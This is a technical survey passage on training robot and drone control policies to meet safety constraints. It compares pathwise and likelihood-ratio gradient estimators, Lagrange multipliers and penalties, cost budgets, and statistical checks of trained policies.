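Jagabathula and colleagues trained policies for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft with SAC, using a reward for staying inside the tube. For box-shaped tubes, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension. With equal weights, a robot that is 1 metre inside the box in one direction and 0.2 metres outside it in another gets a reward of 0.8, although it has left the tube. SAC also maximises a sum over time, so a policy can score higher by leaving the tube briefly if that improves its later margins. The guarantee applies only to trajectories that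 never leave the tube, and maximising this reward doesn't ensure that they stay inside.

### Predicting all the actions at once

A policy can also shorten the chain by outputting a sequence of commands from a single state, as Wiedemann and colleagues' best quadrotor controller did.

The drawback is that the commands in a sequence can't react to anything that happens during it. If a gust adds 0.1 m/s to the drone's speed at the start of a ten-second sequence, the drone ends up a metre off course. In flight, Wiedemann and colleagues restore the feedback by carrying out only the first command, then predicting a new sequence from the new state. But training still treats each sequence as fixed, so over a long sequence with random gusts, it would have to keep the drone far from the pillar to allow for errors that a reacting policy could easily correct.

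*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) also removes the chain through the dynamics. Its policy outputs a block of actions, and its world model predicts the outcome of the block in one pass instead of step by step. Its gradients varied much less in size during training than those of MAAC, an earlier method that uses a single-step model.

Steadier gradients aren't necessarily more accurate. If deviations really grow by 10% per step, a correct prediction of the state 100 steps ahead must have a derivative of about 14,000 with respect to the first state, whether a network computes it in one pass or a hundred. A network with a much smaller derivative will predict that nearby starting states stay close when they actually separate. In the experiments, performance fell when the horizon increased to only 5, which the paper attributes to errors in the model's predictions.

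## When do sampled estimates of the gradient work better than differentiation?

The likelihood-ratio gradient uses the scores of simulated flights, not their derivatives, so a product of Jacobians cannot make it explode. It tends to work better than differentiation when the motion is chaotic, when contact is stiff, or when the score jumps from failure to success. On smooth problems, it is usually much noisier than differentiation. If the score is yes-or-no and every flight in the batch fails, it gives no direction.

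### What reparameterisation changes

Reparameterisation writes each command as $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma \epsilon_t$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\epsilon_t$ is a standard normal number drawn in advance. With these numbers fixed, the whole flight is a deterministic function of $\theta$ that software can differentiate. The average of these derivatives over many flights is the derivative of the average loss, provided the loss has no jumps.

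The noise term $\sigma\epsilon_t$ is a constant, so it disappears when we differentiate a step. It changes where the drone goes, and therefore where we evaluate the closed-loop Jacobians, but differentiating a 200-step flight still means multiplying up to 199 of them together.

### A gradient without the product

The likelihood-ratio gradient starts from the probability density $p_\theta(\tau)$ of a whole trajectory $\tau$. The loss of a given trajectory is a fixed number, so changing $\theta$ changes only how often that trajectory occurs:

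$$\nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(\tau) L(\tau)\, d\tau = \int p_\theta(\tau)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\, L(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The density is a product of the probability of the starting state, of each command, and of each next state:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

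Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes the physics terms and leaves $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. For normally distributed commands, each term is the gradient of the mean command multiplied by $\epsilon_t/\sigma$.

The likelihood-ratio gradient treats the states and commands in this sum as fixed, recorded numbers. It measures how changing $\theta$ would change the probability that the policy produces the recorded flight, whereas a pathwise gradient measures how the flight itself would move. The likelihood-ratio gradient therefore has no deviation to carry from one step to the next.

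In practice, training subtracts a *baseline* $b$ from $L$, which can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. This doesn't change the estimate's average, because probabilities add up to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is therefore zero. Suh and colleagues use the loss of a flight without noise as the baseline. Parmas and colleagues use the average loss of the other flights in the batch.

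When the loss is a sum of costs, training can also weight each command by only the costs that follow it, since a command can't affect earlier ones. The robustness of a whole flight isn't a sum of costs, but training can rewrite it as a sum of changes, as Nägele and colleagues did. Otherwise, every command in the flight gets the same weight, including those issued after the outcome was settled.

### Comparing the variances

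Differentiation works much better on a smooth problem. Suppose the loss is the sum of 200 commands, each with its own parameter and its own noise. The derivative with respect to each parameter is 1, and differentiating through one flight gives this value exactly. Onoda and colleagues calculate that the likelihood-ratio estimate of each derivative has a variance of $d+1$ for a sum of $d$ such commands. With 200 commands the variance is 201, so reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes about 20,000 flights.

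The tent map gives the opposite result. Its loss after 50 steps was a fine zigzag plus a gentle ramp with a slope of 1, and the pathwise gradient needed about $10^{30}$ rollouts to estimate that slope with a typical error of 1. The likelihood-ratio gradient, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the starting value and the average loss as the baseline, has a variance of about 835 per sample, so it needs about 835 rollouts for the same accuracy. This estimate averages losses rather than slopes, and the zigzag adds at most 1 to each loss, so the noise is moderate. The pathwise gradient needs so many more rollouts because the zigzag's slopes are about $10^{15}$ in size and have to cancel almost perfectly before their average is useful.

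Suh and colleagues prove a general limit on the likelihood-ratio gradient's variance. With $N$ rollouts of $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{B_L^2\, B_\pi^2}{N} \cdot \frac{T n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $B_L$ is the largest possible loss, $B_\pi$ limits how strongly the parameters affect a command, and $n$ is the dimension of the noise at each step. The derivatives of the physics don't appear. For a yes-or-no score, $B_L$ is 1 at any horizon, so the limit grows in proportion to $T$. If the loss instead adds up to 1 at every step, $B_L$ can equal $T$, and doubling the horizon multiplies the limit by eight. The pathwise variance can instead grow exponentially with the horizon.

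The drawback is that halving the noise in the commands makes the limit four times as high, because $\sigma^2$ is in the denominator. With less noise, the flights are more alike, and it is harder to tell from their scores which commands were better.

Two of their simulations show the crossover. In the first, they estimated the derivative of a double pendulum's final cost with respect to its starting position. The pendulum's motion is chaotic, and the variance of the pathwise estimate rose above that of the likelihood-ratio estimate as the horizon grew. In the second, one block pushes another towards a goal for 200 steps, and a spring models the contact between them. Pathwise gradients found a good sequence of forces faster when the spring constant was 10, but likelihood-ratio gradients did better when it was 1,000. A smaller time step can reduce the stiffness problem, but it slows the simulation.

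### When a low measured variance is wrong

In the earlier example, where a gust decides between success and failure, the pathwise gradient was zero for every flight, although the true derivative was about 0.4. Replacing the jump in the score with a steep ramp corrects the average but makes the variance large. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the derivative is 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere. About one flight in 2,500 lands on the ramp, so the average is about 0.4 and the true variance is about 400.

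But 96% of batches of 100 flights miss the ramp, so their estimated gradient and measured variance are both zero, as in the crash-penalty example. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. Making the ramp ten times narrower raises the true variance tenfold and makes a misleading batch even more likely. Friction simulators routinely cause this problem because they replace the sudden switch between sticking and sliding with a narrow ramp, and a narrower ramp is more realistic. The likelihood-ratio gradient needs only the scores. With a baseline of one half, it estimates the true derivative, 0.4, from 100 flights with a typical error of 0.03.

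In a friction task, a force had to move an object resting on another. Training with pathwise gradients improved performance faster at first, but the object was then pushed off the edge and performance collapsed. In a tennis task with a 200-step horizon and a 21-parameter policy, the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls, while the one trained with likelihood-ratio gradients learned to return them from different starting positions.

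### Estimating the gradient of a success probability

The probability of meeting a requirement is the average of an indicator $I$, which is 1 for a flight that meets it and 0 for one that doesn't. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this identity to define its objective. The likelihood-ratio gradient follows at once:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{P}(\text{success}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[I \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

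This is correct on average for any requirement, however long the flight and however rough the physics.

Sampled estimates are difficult to use when successes are rare. If one rollout in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing no successes. Every score is then zero, and so is the estimated gradient. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one success, and the update then makes the policy more likely to repeat that rollout's random commands. In a 200-step drone flight, these commands contain 800 random numbers, most of which probably had little to do with the success.

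A similar problem occurs at the end of training. If 99% of flights are safe, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no crash, in which case every score is 1. The estimated gradient is then zero if the batch average is used as a baseline, and pure noise if there is no baseline.

A graded score such as robustness distinguishes a flight that narrowly fails from one that fails badly. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compared training on average robustness with training on the probability of success in two simulated robot navigation tasks. Training on average robustness produced both higher robustness and a higher probability of success, so training on the probability directly must have stopped short of its maximum. The graded score was easier to learn from, even though the policy that maximises it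 can differ from the one most likely to succeed.

A score that adds up over time can also change the goal. For "eventually" requirements, *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) replaces the indicator with

$$\sum_t e^{\beta\, \mathrm{sat}_t}$$

where $\mathrm{sat}_t$ records whether the inner condition holds at step $t$. The paper gives a bound under which the loss in success probability shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows. If $\mathrm{sat}_t$ is 1 on the pad and 0 elsewhere, there is a counterexample. Let one policy touch the pad for a single step in every flight, and let another reach it in only half of all flights but stay for 100 steps. For large $\beta$, the second policy earns about 50 times as much, although it fails half the time.

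When successes are very rare, differentiating a graded score may be the better choice. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* differentiates smoothed robustness through a simulator with soft contacts, so an attempt that misses its target, such as a drone hitting a ping-pong ball outside the target area, still gives a direction for improvement. The method had the highest average success rate on five of six drone and robot-arm tasks, even though the competing reinforcement learning methods were rewarded for partial progress. Its gradient treats the recorded observations as constants, which removes one source of explosion by leaving out the policy's reactions. The method also trains a population of policies that share gradients and push each other towards different behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of differentiation.

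### Mixing the two estimates

If $g_1$ is a pathwise estimate and $g_0$ a likelihood-ratio estimate, any weighted average of them is also an estimate:

$$g_\alpha = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_0$$

If $g_0$ and $g_1$ are independent and correct on average, their mixture has the lowest variance when $\alpha = V_0/(V_0+V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are their variances. This is called *inverse-variance weighting*. For example, with variances of 1 and 4, the noisier estimate gets a weight of 0.2, and the mixture has a variance of 0.8.

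Parmas and colleagues choose a new weight at every step of the backward pass, in a method called *total propagation*:

1. At the current step, compute both estimates of how the remaining cost depends on the state.
2. Measure their variances across the simulated flights and take the weighted average.
3. Pass this average back to the previous step, as if it were the ordinary gradient.

The pathwise gradient can therefore contribute over a few backward steps and lose influence once its variance grows. Truncation also keeps only short products, but in total propagation the likelihood-ratio estimate supplies the distant effects that truncation discards. Where the pathwise variance had grown to over a million times that of the other estimators, total propagation still had 10% to 50% less variance than the likelihood-ratio estimate alone, for batches of up to 250 flights.

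The success rates over 100 repetitions show how much the noise level matters:

| Task | Pathwise | Likelihood-ratio | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, noise variance × 0.01 | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, noise variance × 16 | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Unicycle, low noise | 80% | 47% | 94% |

With little noise, the simulated flights were too similar for their scores to show a clear trend, so the likelihood-ratio gradient did worse than differentiation. When Parmas and colleagues made the noise variance in these flights 100 times larger for the first task, total propagation's success rate rose from 82% to 96%.

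### Deciding when to trust the derivative

Inverse-variance weighting fails when the measured variance is misleading. For a yes-or-no constraint, every pathwise derivative is zero, so the measured $V_1$ is zero and $\alpha$ becomes 1. The mixture then gives no weight to the other estimate, which is the only one that contains any information.

The *α-order estimator* of Suh and colleagues adds an accuracy condition. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the error of $g_0$ that holds with high probability, and let $\gamma$ be the largest error we will accept. The weight must satisfy

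$$\varepsilon + \alpha \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert \le \gamma$$

The mixture differs from $g_0$ by $\alpha(g_1 - g_0)$, so its error can't exceed the left-hand side. Within this limit, the method uses the weight that gives the lowest measured variance. With $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and a gap of 2 between the estimates, the pathwise gradient can have a weight of at most 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\gamma$, the method uses $g_0$ alone. Small batches make $\varepsilon$ large, so the method can end up using only the likelihood-ratio gradient when that gradient is noisiest.

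Onoda and colleagues reran these experiments in 2026 and found that $\gamma$ had to be set anywhere from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task, partly because $\gamma$ is an absolute error and gradients differ greatly in size between tasks. In a task where a thrown ball can hit a wall, the estimator worked with 1,000 samples, but with 10 its weight on the pathwise gradient fell to zero.

Their alternative, *discontinuity detection composite gradient* (DDCG), checks whether the variation in the slopes is large enough to explain the variation in the scores. It uses inverse-variance weighting only if

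$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \ge \frac{2(1-c)\,\mathrm{Var}[L]}{\sigma^2} - 2\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat v$ is the measured variance of the pathwise derivatives, $\varepsilon_v$ an allowance for sampling error, $\bar g$ their average, and $c$ a tolerance set to 0.3. Otherwise it uses the likelihood-ratio gradient. In the gust example, half the flights score 0 and half score 1, so the variance of the scores is 0.25, and the right-hand side is 0.35. All the slopes are zero, so the left-hand side is practically zero. The test correctly rejects the pathwise gradient.

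DDCG matched or beat the α-order estimator on the original tasks, and any $c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 worked. On the friction task, it remained reliable with five samples, while the α-order estimator got worse unless $\gamma$ was retuned. In the stiff pushing task, however, both methods gave weights close to those of plain inverse-variance weighting. The stiff spring made the gradient noisy but did not produce misleading batches.

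IVW-H, a per-step mixture that worked well on the cart-pole, hopper and Ant, calculates a separate inverse-variance weight for every time step and every component of the action. On the hopper and the Ant, it did better than plain inverse-variance weighting, while the α-order estimator did not, at any value of $\gamma$ tried from 10 to a million. If bias from jumps had been the main problem, some value of $\gamma$ should have helped. These tasks have graded rewards, though, so the result doesn't carry over to a yes-or-no constraint.

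### Rewards that are only partly differentiable

Drone racing combines both kinds of reward. The drone earns more as it approaches a gate, and it gets a fixed bonus for flying through. The bonus adds nothing to the gradient computed by backpropagation, so training can produce a policy that hovers near the gate without flying through it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ABPT*, recover the missing signal with a critic $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total future reward, including bonuses, from a state and an action. Their amended backpropagation through time maximises the average of two quantities:

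$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^N Q(s_N,a_N)\Big] + \tfrac12\, Q(s_0,a_0)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the window, 96 steps in the experiments, and $\gamma$ is again the discount. The first half is the usual short-window objective. The second half is the critic's prediction at the start of the window. Its gradient passes through the critic and the policy but not through the dynamics, so it can reflect a distant bonus without a product of Jacobians. The critic learns about the bonus from sampled rewards, and the policy then uses the critic's slope, which may be inaccurate.

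This method reached the highest reward of the four tested on hovering, tracking, landing and racing. In the race, full backpropagation did worst, and SHAC also did much worse than PPO, which never differentiates the reward. When *VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed the first half of the objective, landing got much worse but racing barely changed, so nearly all of the method's performance in the race came from the critic's prediction.

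They also tried replacing the bonus with a smooth function that rises steeply near the gate. With one version, the drone passed about as many gates as with the amended method, but results varied much more between runs. The smooth bonus also encouraged the drone to hover near a gate and collect partial rewards instead of flying on. The amended method always weights its two halves equally, and Li and colleagues warn that training can still degrade when rewards without derivatives dominate the total. They avoided adaptive mixtures because estimating variances at every step made training extremely slow in their simulator. IVW-H reduces this slowdown by measuring the variances across robots already running in parallel.

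### Real trajectories with learned derivatives

A learned model can supply derivatives when the simulator has none. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2025) uses the simulator to compute each next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and a neural network $\hat f$ only for the backward pass. The network learns from recorded transitions, and the backward pass evaluates its derivatives at the simulator's states. Prediction errors therefore can't accumulate along the trajectory, and the critic learns from states that the simulator produced.

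They tested this with six simulated bodies, including an Ant, a humanoid and a robot hand. With 4 million samples, the method scored higher on average than PPO with 160 million and SAC with 40 million. When the network also predicted the trajectory, average final performance fell to little more than half, and the gradients agreed less closely in direction with those of a differentiable simulator. They then used the method to train policies for a real four-legged robot in a simulator that provides no derivatives, first for walking and then for balancing on its front legs.

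Learned derivatives don't remove the problem of long horizons, because the network's Jacobians are still multiplied together across the rollout. Amigo and colleagues differentiate through short windows, 16 steps for the walking robot, and usually add a critic. Their method also needs rewards with useful gradients. A fixed bonus for staying upright, for example, has a derivative of zero whichever model the Jacobians come from.

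## What do penalties and Lagrange multipliers solve, and what do they leave unsolved?

Training usually has a goal besides its constraint, such as saving time or energy. Penalties and Lagrange multipliers combine the two in one loss and set the constraint's weight. The constraint's gradient still passes through the same chain of Jacobians, and scaling it can't correct a random direction or supply missing information. When the gradient is usable, though, a multiplier can work well, even through 300 steps of quadrotor flight.

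### Three ways to combine a goal and a constraint

Let $J(\theta)$ be the task loss, such as energy use, and let $C(\theta)$ measure how poorly the flight meets the constraint. We want to minimise $J$ while keeping $C$ at or below a limit $\xi$. For an STL requirement, $C$ can be the negative of the robustness, with $\xi = 0$.

A *penalty* adds a fixed multiple $w$ of the violation:

$$J(\theta) + w\,\max(0,\, C(\theta) - \xi)$$

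Many methods square the violation. A *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a weight that changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,(C(\theta) - \xi), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (C(\theta) - \xi)\big)$$

The policy takes gradient steps that lower $\mathcal{L}$. Meanwhile $\lambda$ rises as long as the policy violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. The *augmented Lagrangian* combines a multiplier with a squared penalty of strength $\mu$:

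$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(\theta, \lambda) = J(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\Big[\max\big(0,\, \lambda + \mu (C(\theta) - \xi)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big]$$

After each round of minimisation, $\lambda$ takes the value $\max(0, \lambda + \mu(C - \xi))$.

Suppose passing the pillar at a clearance of $\theta$ metres uses $\theta^2$ extra energy, and the clearance must be at least 0.5, which makes 0.5 the best choice. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\max(0, 0.5 - \theta)^2$, gives 0.417 for $\mu = 10$ and 0.490 for $\mu = 100$, and no finite $\mu$ reaches 0.5. The augmented Lagrangian with $\mu = 10$ gives 0.417, 0.486 and 0.498 in its first three rounds. Each round cuts the shortfall to a sixth of its previous value, and the multiplier approaches 1.

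### The same gradient, multiplied by a number

If the constraint is a minimum clearance $h$ with critical time $t^*$, the gradient of the Lagrangian is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta J - \lambda \Big(\frac{ds_{t^*}}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla h(s_{t^*})$$

The derivative $ds_{t^*}/d\theta$ contains the same products of Jacobians as before. A penalty replaces $\lambda$ with $w$, and the augmented Lagrangian replaces it with $\max(0, \lambda + \mu(C - \xi))$.

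Suppose the constraint's gradient grows by 10% per step over 145 steps and reaches a length of one million, while the task's gradient has a length of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, clipping their sum to length 1 leaves the task with about a millionth of the update. At the constrained optimum, the task's gradient and $\lambda$ times the constraint's gradient must cancel, so if the gradients have roughly the same lengths there as here, the correct $\lambda$ is about one millionth. With a multiplier step size of 0.05, a violation of 0.1 changes $\lambda$ by 0.005, which is 5,000 times its correct value. Clipping the two gradients separately would preserve the task's share, but in a chaotic rollout the direction of the constraint's gradient would still be close to random.

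A vanishing gradient causes the opposite problem. The drone that hovers in a dead end, three metres from the pad, might have a constraint gradient of length $10^{-9}$. Its multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 per update and reaches 3,000 after 20,000 updates, but the constraint still contributes only 0.000003 to the update. If the drone later escapes for some other reason and lands with a margin of ten centimetres, $\lambda$ falls by 0.005 per update. It would take 600,000 updates to return to zero, and until it has fallen far enough, the constraint can outweigh the task objective in the update.

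### Choosing the weight by hand

Meng and Fan train on a fixed penalty, which their ablations on the driving task show can work well over short horizons. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{perf}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \max(0,\, \gamma - \tilde\rho)$$

where $L_{\text{perf}}$ is often the average distance to the goal, $\tilde\rho$ the smoothed robustness and $\gamma$ the required margin. They acknowledge that this term can't guarantee satisfaction, but report high satisfaction rates without much tuning. The number of training cases mattered. With 800 cases, the driving policy met its requirement in 94% of them but in only 84% of new ones. With 50,000, it achieved about 96% in both.

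In another task, a ship had to avoid obstacles without straying from the centre of a river for too long. When Meng and Fan moved one obstacle and enlarged another beyond anything in training, the safety rate was 6%, and 54% of short stretches of the voyage met the full requirement. They then added a backup that searches over possible commands whenever the policy's predicted path breaks a rule. The safety rate rose to 100%, and 85% of stretches met the full requirement. The penalty and the trained policy were unchanged, so the improvement came from the extra computation during the voyage.

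Too strong a penalty can make a policy too conservative. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training and flying quadrotors, gives the example of a landing with a steep penalty for being away from the target. Because gradient descent searches only locally, it may settle on a slow, conservative descent and miss a faster solution. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not measure it.

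### Letting training choose the weight

Tan and colleagues measured this trade-off. They backpropagated through nine-second, 300-step quadrotor flights among four cylindrical obstacles. The cost of each step is about 1 at an obstacle's surface, falls towards zero with distance, and can't exceed 2 inside the obstacle. They combine these costs across the steps of each flight, then across flights, using a smoothed maximum called the *log-mean-exp*. One multiplier keeps the result below 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of roughly 26 centimetres at the worst step.

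The test used 10,240 flights of up to 600 steps, each with an obstacle between the start and the goal:

| Treatment of the constraint | Reached goal | Collided | Task cost | Smoothed worst step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ fixed at 4 | 100% | 99.23% | 0.34 | 1.122 |
| $\lambda$ fixed at 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | 6.76 | 0.450 |
| $\lambda$ fixed at 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | 12.05 | 0.504 |
| $\lambda$ adapted during training | 100% | 0.44% | 1.17 | 0.571 |
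| Fixed penalty from an earlier method | 100% | 0.00% | 1.70 | 0.019 |

(A flight could both collide and reach its goal, because the simulated obstacles did not stop the drone.)

The adapted multiplier ended at 2.29, yet it produced a far safer policy than a fixed weight of 4. If each run had found the best policy for its weight, the larger weight would have given the lower constraint cost. At $\lambda = 4$, the test loss is $0.34 + 4 \times 1.122 = 4.8$ for the policy trained with that weight, but $1.17 + 4 \times 0.571 = 3.5$ for the adapted one. The adapted policy also has the lower loss at weights of 16 and 32. This comparison is approximate because training combined the flights slightly differently, but it suggests that the fixed-weight runs got stuck before finding the best policies for their weights. The adapted multiplier started at 8, and may have helped by first pushing the policy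 away from the obstacles and then decreasing.

The last row shows that a fixed penalty can also work. This penalty comes from an earlier quadrotor method that adds up a collision cost over the flight, and it gave the drone much more clearance at a higher task cost. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and packed them closer together, its success rate dropped to 58.3%, compared with 99.0% for the adapted multiplier, though neither policy avoided all collisions.

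The multiplier needed a carefully shaped cost. When Tan and colleagues replaced their bounded cost with an unbounded one, $\lambda$ kept growing throughout training, because a deep collision raised it a lot while a safe flight barely lowered it. If a bad update adds 1 and a good one subtracts 0.01, undoing one bad update takes a hundred good ones. However, bounding the cost does not bound its gradient, because the chain of Jacobians still multiplies the cost's slope. The 300-step gradient was evidently usable on this quadrotor, but Tan and colleagues don't report how large it was.

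Satisfying the limit in training also does not ensure that it holds elsewhere. On the obstructed test flights, the average smoothed cost was 0.571, well above the limit of 0.35.

### What the guarantees assume

A penalty that isn't squared can recover the constrained solution exactly. In the clearance example, $\theta^2 + w\max(0, 0.5 - \theta)$ has its minimum at $\theta = 0.25$ when $w = 0.5$, but at $\theta = 0.5$ for any $w$ of 1 or more. In general, the weight must exceed the multiplier at the constrained solution, and the problem must meet some regularity conditions. Meng and Fan's penalty has this form.

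For a single active constraint, the required multiplier is the length of the task gradient divided by the length of the constraint gradient, both measured at the solution. If the constraint gradient is nearly zero there, the required weight is very large, and if it is exactly zero, there may be no finite weight that works. If the constraint gradient is huge, a small weight is enough, but the loss has a very steep slope on one side of the solution, and an ordinary update can overshoot. An exact penalty puts the minimum at the constrained solution but doesn't ensure that gradient descent will find it.

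Tan and colleagues' convergence proof for their multiplier method rests on a similar assumption. The constraint's gradient must be longer than some fixed positive number $\nu$ whenever the policy violates the limit or comes close to it. This assumption excludes the drone in the dead end. The multiplier may also have to exceed $2B_J/\nu$, where $B_J$ is the largest length of the task gradient, before the proof can show that the violation shrinks. With $B_J = 1$ and $\nu = 10^{-9}$, this threshold is two billion.

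The theorem also assumes step sizes that shrink towards zero, with the multiplier's shrinking faster than the policy's. In the experiment, the listed step sizes were 0.05 for the multiplier and 0.0005 for the policy. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that training keeps returning to policies that nearly satisfy the limit, so the policy at any particular stopping point may violate it.

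### Why a budget is easier to optimise

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a decision problem with a limit on the expected sum of step costs. Because the cost is additive, a second critic can predict what remains of it, so training can stop the backward pass after a short window and still account for later violations. The multiplier only sets the weight on the cost and plays no part in shortening the backward pass.

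Predictions of how a policy update will change the total cost must match the task's horizon. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, point out that many safe reinforcement learning algorithms use formulas for discounted costs over an infinite horizon, even when the constraint limits undiscounted costs over a finite one. In one simple test, the standard estimate of the change was wrong by more than 100%.

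Dai and colleagues differentiate through the simulator instead, and choose each update without a running multiplier. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward, $q$ the gradient of the total cost, $c$ the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and $r$ the longest update they trust. They solve

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad c + q^\top \delta \le 0, \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le r$$

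If the policy is over budget and $c/\lVert q \rVert$ is greater than $r$, no trusted update is predicted to fix the violation. The method then ignores the reward and takes a step of length $r$ against $q$. A small gradient in the right direction still produces a full-sized step, whereas under the multiplier it would have little effect until $\lambda$ had grown.

An exploding gradient is more troublesome. With $c = 0.1$ and a gradient of length one million, an update of length $10^{-7}$ appears to be enough under a linear prediction. But Dai and colleagues show that the error in this prediction can be as large as half the curvature times the squared length of the update. Curvature can also grow exponentially over a long unstable rollout, so the prediction may be reliable only for extremely small updates.

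### What a sum of costs misses

A budget is easy to use, but the earlier example of the drone touching the pillar showed that it is a poor substitute for a required probability. A strict enough budget does still give protection. By the *union bound*, a 1,000-step task fails in at most 5% of runs if the probability of failure at each step is at most 0.005%.

This rule is about right if failures are independent, since 4.9% of rollouts then fail. But if failures come in streaks of 100 steps, a rate of 0.005% per step means that only 0.05% of rollouts fail, so the rule is a hundred times stricter than necessary.

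If 5% of a policy's runs fail for 100 steps each, the expected number of failed steps per run is 5, the same as for a policy that fails for 5 steps in every run.

Tan and colleagues measured how well different scores separate flights that collide from flights that don't. For each score, they calculated the probability that a random colliding flight scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 1.000 for the largest step cost, 0.998 for the smoothed maximum and only 0.697 for the sum. The sum also depended heavily on the length of the flight.

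This makes a budget hard to set. Dai and colleagues' method, trained with the same step cost and a budget of 5, produced a policy that reached its goal in 10.3% of flights. A budget of 40 raised this to 97.7%, but 92.75% of flights collided. With this cost, a flight uses up a budget of 5 in 37 steps at a safe distance of half a metre from an obstacle, or in about five steps at the obstacle's surface.

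We could instead apply a penalty of 1 at the first failed step and none afterwards. The expected total penalty would then equal the failure probability exactly, but the state would have to record whether a failure has already happened. The penalty would also have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training would need likelihood-ratio estimates or a smoothed penalty.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example in which costs on the final outcome lead to an absurd choice. A computer must send a packet without interference. On one route, a hacker always reads the packet but lets it through. On the other, a hacker steals it with probability $p$, and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the second route can satisfy the requirement. Let $R$ be the recurring cost after the packet arrives and $S$ the cost after a theft.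 The long-run average costs are

$$R \quad \text{for the first route}, \qquad pS + (1-p)R \quad \text{for the second}$$

The second has the lower cost only if $R > S$, so we would have to penalise delivery more than theft. Reading the packet happens only once, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. In a finite task, penalising that event directly would help, but someone would have to anticipate it. Voloshin and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only the policies most likely to satisfy the requirement, then minimising cost among them.

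An algorithm can also enforce a minimum probability of satisfying a constraint throughout training. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) adds task progress and remaining time to the state. A drone with a delivery to make can explore while there is plenty of time. When a lower bound on its chance of finishing gets too low, the algorithm chooses an action that brings it closer to completion. This keeps the probability above the required level in every episode, including the first, whereas a penalty may work only after long training. The method uses no gradients, but it needs a finite set of states and advance knowledge of which moves are likely to succeed.

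### Checking the policy after training

None of these methods certifies the final network, but we can test it without computing gradients. Hashemi and colleagues draw 100,000 starting states from a chosen distribution, run the trained policy from each, and sort the trajectories by robustness. The policy passes if no more than nine trajectories violate the requirement.

If the true failure rate were 0.02%, we would expect 20 failures, with about a 0.5% chance of seeing nine or fewer. Hashemi and colleagues get the same figure from the theory of *order statistics*, which describes the positions of values in a sorted sample. They conclude with 99.5% confidence that the policy succeeds from at least 99.98% of starts. The same test would give only 54% confidence in a success rate of at least 99.99%.

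A weaker guarantee needs far fewer runs. If 299 flights in a row succeed, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99%. The number of runs depends on the failure rate we will accept and the confidence we want, not on the horizon. The starts must be freshly sampled after the policy is chosen, because choosing the best of many policies on the same starts would make the result too optimistic.

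The percentage applies only to starts drawn from the distribution that Hashemi and colleagues sampled. In the drone landing, the starting positions of the drone and the platform could vary by at most 0.1 from their planned values. Even within that range, a small group of starts could fail every time. *Reachability analysis*, which computes every state the system could enter, can cover all starts, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that long horizons and deep networks make it difficult.

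Their certificate also assumes deterministic dynamics. In a separate task with a horizon of about 50 steps, they added random disturbances and ran each policy 1,000 times. A policy trained without noise met its requirement in 65.4% of runs, while one trained with noise met it in 94.4%. To cover wind, the test would have to draw random gusts as well as random starts.

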